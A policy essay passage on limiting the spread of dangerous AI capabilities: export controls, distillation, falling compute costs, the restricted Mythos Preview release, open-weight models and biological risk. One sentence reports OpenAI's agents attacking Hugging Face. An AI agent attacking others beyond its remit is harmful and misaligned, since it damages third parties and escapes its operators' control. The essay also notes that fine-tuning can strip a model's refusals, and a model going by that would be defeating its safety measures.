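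The same November rule removed American export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added these controls, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the framework. American policy on the spread of AI now relies mostly on chip controls, although the government can still block access to a particular model, as the cut-off of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed.

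### What governments can do about distillation

Distillation now concerns governments as well as companies, and members of Congress have called hearings. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs the Georgetown research centre CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, urged caution about making distillation the main target. She thinks several other factors, some of them legitimate, matter at least as much to Chinese progress. She also worries that a crackdown could limit how American companies sell their products or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks.

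She suggests two modest steps. The Justice Department could state that antitrust law allows companies to defend jointly against distillation. Companies already tell each other about some attempts, but their lawyers advise them to hold back for fear of breaking that law. The FBI and intelligence agencies could also find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether the Chinese government helps them.

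Any defence against distillation has to cover every strong American model to work well. As Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' answers harder to collect, Moonshot started distilling models from Google and Meta, according to one of Reuters' sources.

US policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that removing the models from the internet would be difficult, but that Congress could make it illegal to download or deploy them. Such a law would hurt Moonshot's business and might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers. It would do almost nothing for nonproliferation, because criminals planning to break into a hospital's network would ignore it.

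### Why the price keeps falling

Even if every government guarded its chips, no developer published model weights and nobody stole them, dangerous capabilities would still spread, though more slowly, because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Chips do more calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

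Epoch AI has estimated both rates. Between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Calculations per dollar rose by about 30% a year. At the central estimate, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* of about 3.7 each year, and a model that costs *C* today comes within a budget *b* after

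*t* = ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*g*)

years. The table starts from the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training cost in 2025.

| Budget | Years to wait, if compute needs halve every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| $5 million | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| $500,000 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

These estimated waits leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and assume that the better methods become known to everyone. Epoch AI's rate also predates the recent shift towards reinforcement learning, which may improve faster or slower. The waits are still much longer than the few months an open-weight model usually takes to match a closed one, so new capabilities now spread widely through open releases rather than falling costs. If open releases stopped, falling costs would limit how long denial could last.

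Running a model gets cheaper too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run open models about as good as the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier.

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of better compute efficiency: an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability every year, and a performance effect, in which the richest developers use their larger budgets to reach more advanced capabilities. New dangerous capabilities should therefore tend to appear first at a few big companies. If those companies test for them and report what they find, everyone else gets some warning.

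Nuclear weapons also became affordable to more countries over time, and this did not lead to the dozens of nuclear states that Kennedy feared. But the cost of a bomb fell slowly enough for treaties and alliances to keep up, and most countries that could afford one didn't want it.

### Buying time

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that keeping a capability scarce forever would require controls on more and more people as it became cheaper. She would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to prepare for when anyone can have it.

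A buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than defenders need, so the strategy has the same form as a monopoly-based one, with *L* now the length of the buffer and *T* the time defenders need. The chip controls, restricted releases and measures against distillation can all be judged by how many months they add to *L*. Trump seems to think about chips in a similar way. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in November that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

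### Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt so far to create a buffer. Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, the company gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 others that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

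Defenders, including Firefox's developers, did use the time. But finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them, and Anthropic said at the launch that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to do this before publishing what they found.

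The buffer was incomplete because an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of its release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability the same month. If a competitor is about to sell a comparable model, a company that holds its own back gains only the few weeks until then, unless the competitor's safeguards are good.

The arrival of open-weight models matters more, because nobody can restrict what people do with them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed one full attack on a simulated company network, but it was far weaker than the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws.

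By October, the open model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models at hacking. That put it at roughly their level of March or April, close to Mythos Preview or a little short of it. For general ability, scaling01 forecast a longer lag of eleven months. The buffer before open models catch up probably lasts six to eleven months for the full set of skills, and less than four months for some of them.

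Six months is enough for a company like Google to find and fix its most serious software flaws and distribute the fixes, perhaps twice over, but not enough to protect everyone who uses the software. Hospitals and factories often run equipment for many years without updating it, and some makers no longer provide updates. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and a capable model makes that comparison quick. So people who install updates late may be worse off during those six months than before.

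### Why biology needs longer

Developers can fix a software flaw on a billion devices in a few weeks, but protecting people from a new virus takes longer because it requires a vaccine or drug that works, factories to make it and clinics to deliver it. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. It took nearly another year for half the world's people to receive a dose.

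A buffer as long as the one Mythos Preview provided would barely cover the first of those steps, and defenders could not begin it because they would not know which pathogen to prepare for. They would have to spend the time on general defences, such as better air filtration, stocks of protective masks and early outbreak detection, which take years to build and cost money whether or not an attack comes.

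Unlike hacking, making a biological weapon still requires an attacker with a capable model to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. That gives governments something physical to guard, a little like fissile material, even after the knowledge has spread. Horowitz and Kahn also think it is uncertain whether chatbots would help unskilled people make biological weapons, and they compare the risk with that of having more physics PhDs.

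The case for denial is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, because the defences take much longer to put in place. Denial also takes less away from legitimate users in biology. Most customers would never notice if a model refused to help with dangerous pathogens, while a model that refused all hacking requests would be much less useful to people who defend networks. A developer could sensibly release a model's hacking skills after a few months and withhold its most dangerous biological skills for years. Open-weight developers would need to leave those biological skills out of the model altogether, since users can remove a refusal by fine-tuning.

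### What restriction costs

Restriction gives power to the people who decide who gets access. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and most of the best-known ones were large American organisations. In June the US government decided who could use Mythos 5. Both may have chosen well, but small software companies and foreign ministries had no say. The nuclear regime also favoured the states that already had weapons. They promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament but set no deadline, and when the Cold War ended the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons between them.

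Toner would make developers disclose more while protecting their secrets better. She wants companies to report the results of their safety tests, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how much of their own research AI has taken over. Where publishing would be dangerous, they could tell only the government or an outside auditor. This information would not help a rival much, because it overlaps little with the weights, training methods and data that a thief would want. Disclosure would not determine who gets access, but it would let outsiders see whether a restriction was justified.

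Restrictions also hinder academic researchers, who routinely distil commercial models. Toner warns that systems built to catch hostile distillers will also block legitimate customers. Hugging Face relied on open-weight models when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so a policy that removed such models would have left it with fewer defences. Stricter vetting of staff might stop some spies, but American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, and Toner asks for "a scalpel" rather than broad measures against immigrants.

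Excluded states may also stop cooperating. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it permanently divided the world into states allowed the bomb and states not allowed it, which the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The treaty did offer the second group help with peaceful nuclear technology, but the November chip rule offers nothing similar to Malaysia or Brazil. Their companies now need licences that American companies in the same country do not, because BIS thinks chips are likely to leak through them. Analysts told CNA that Beijing is ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

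China could respond more cheaply by ending its need for American chips. Several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, told Lin that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, chip controls will give defenders less time than they do now.
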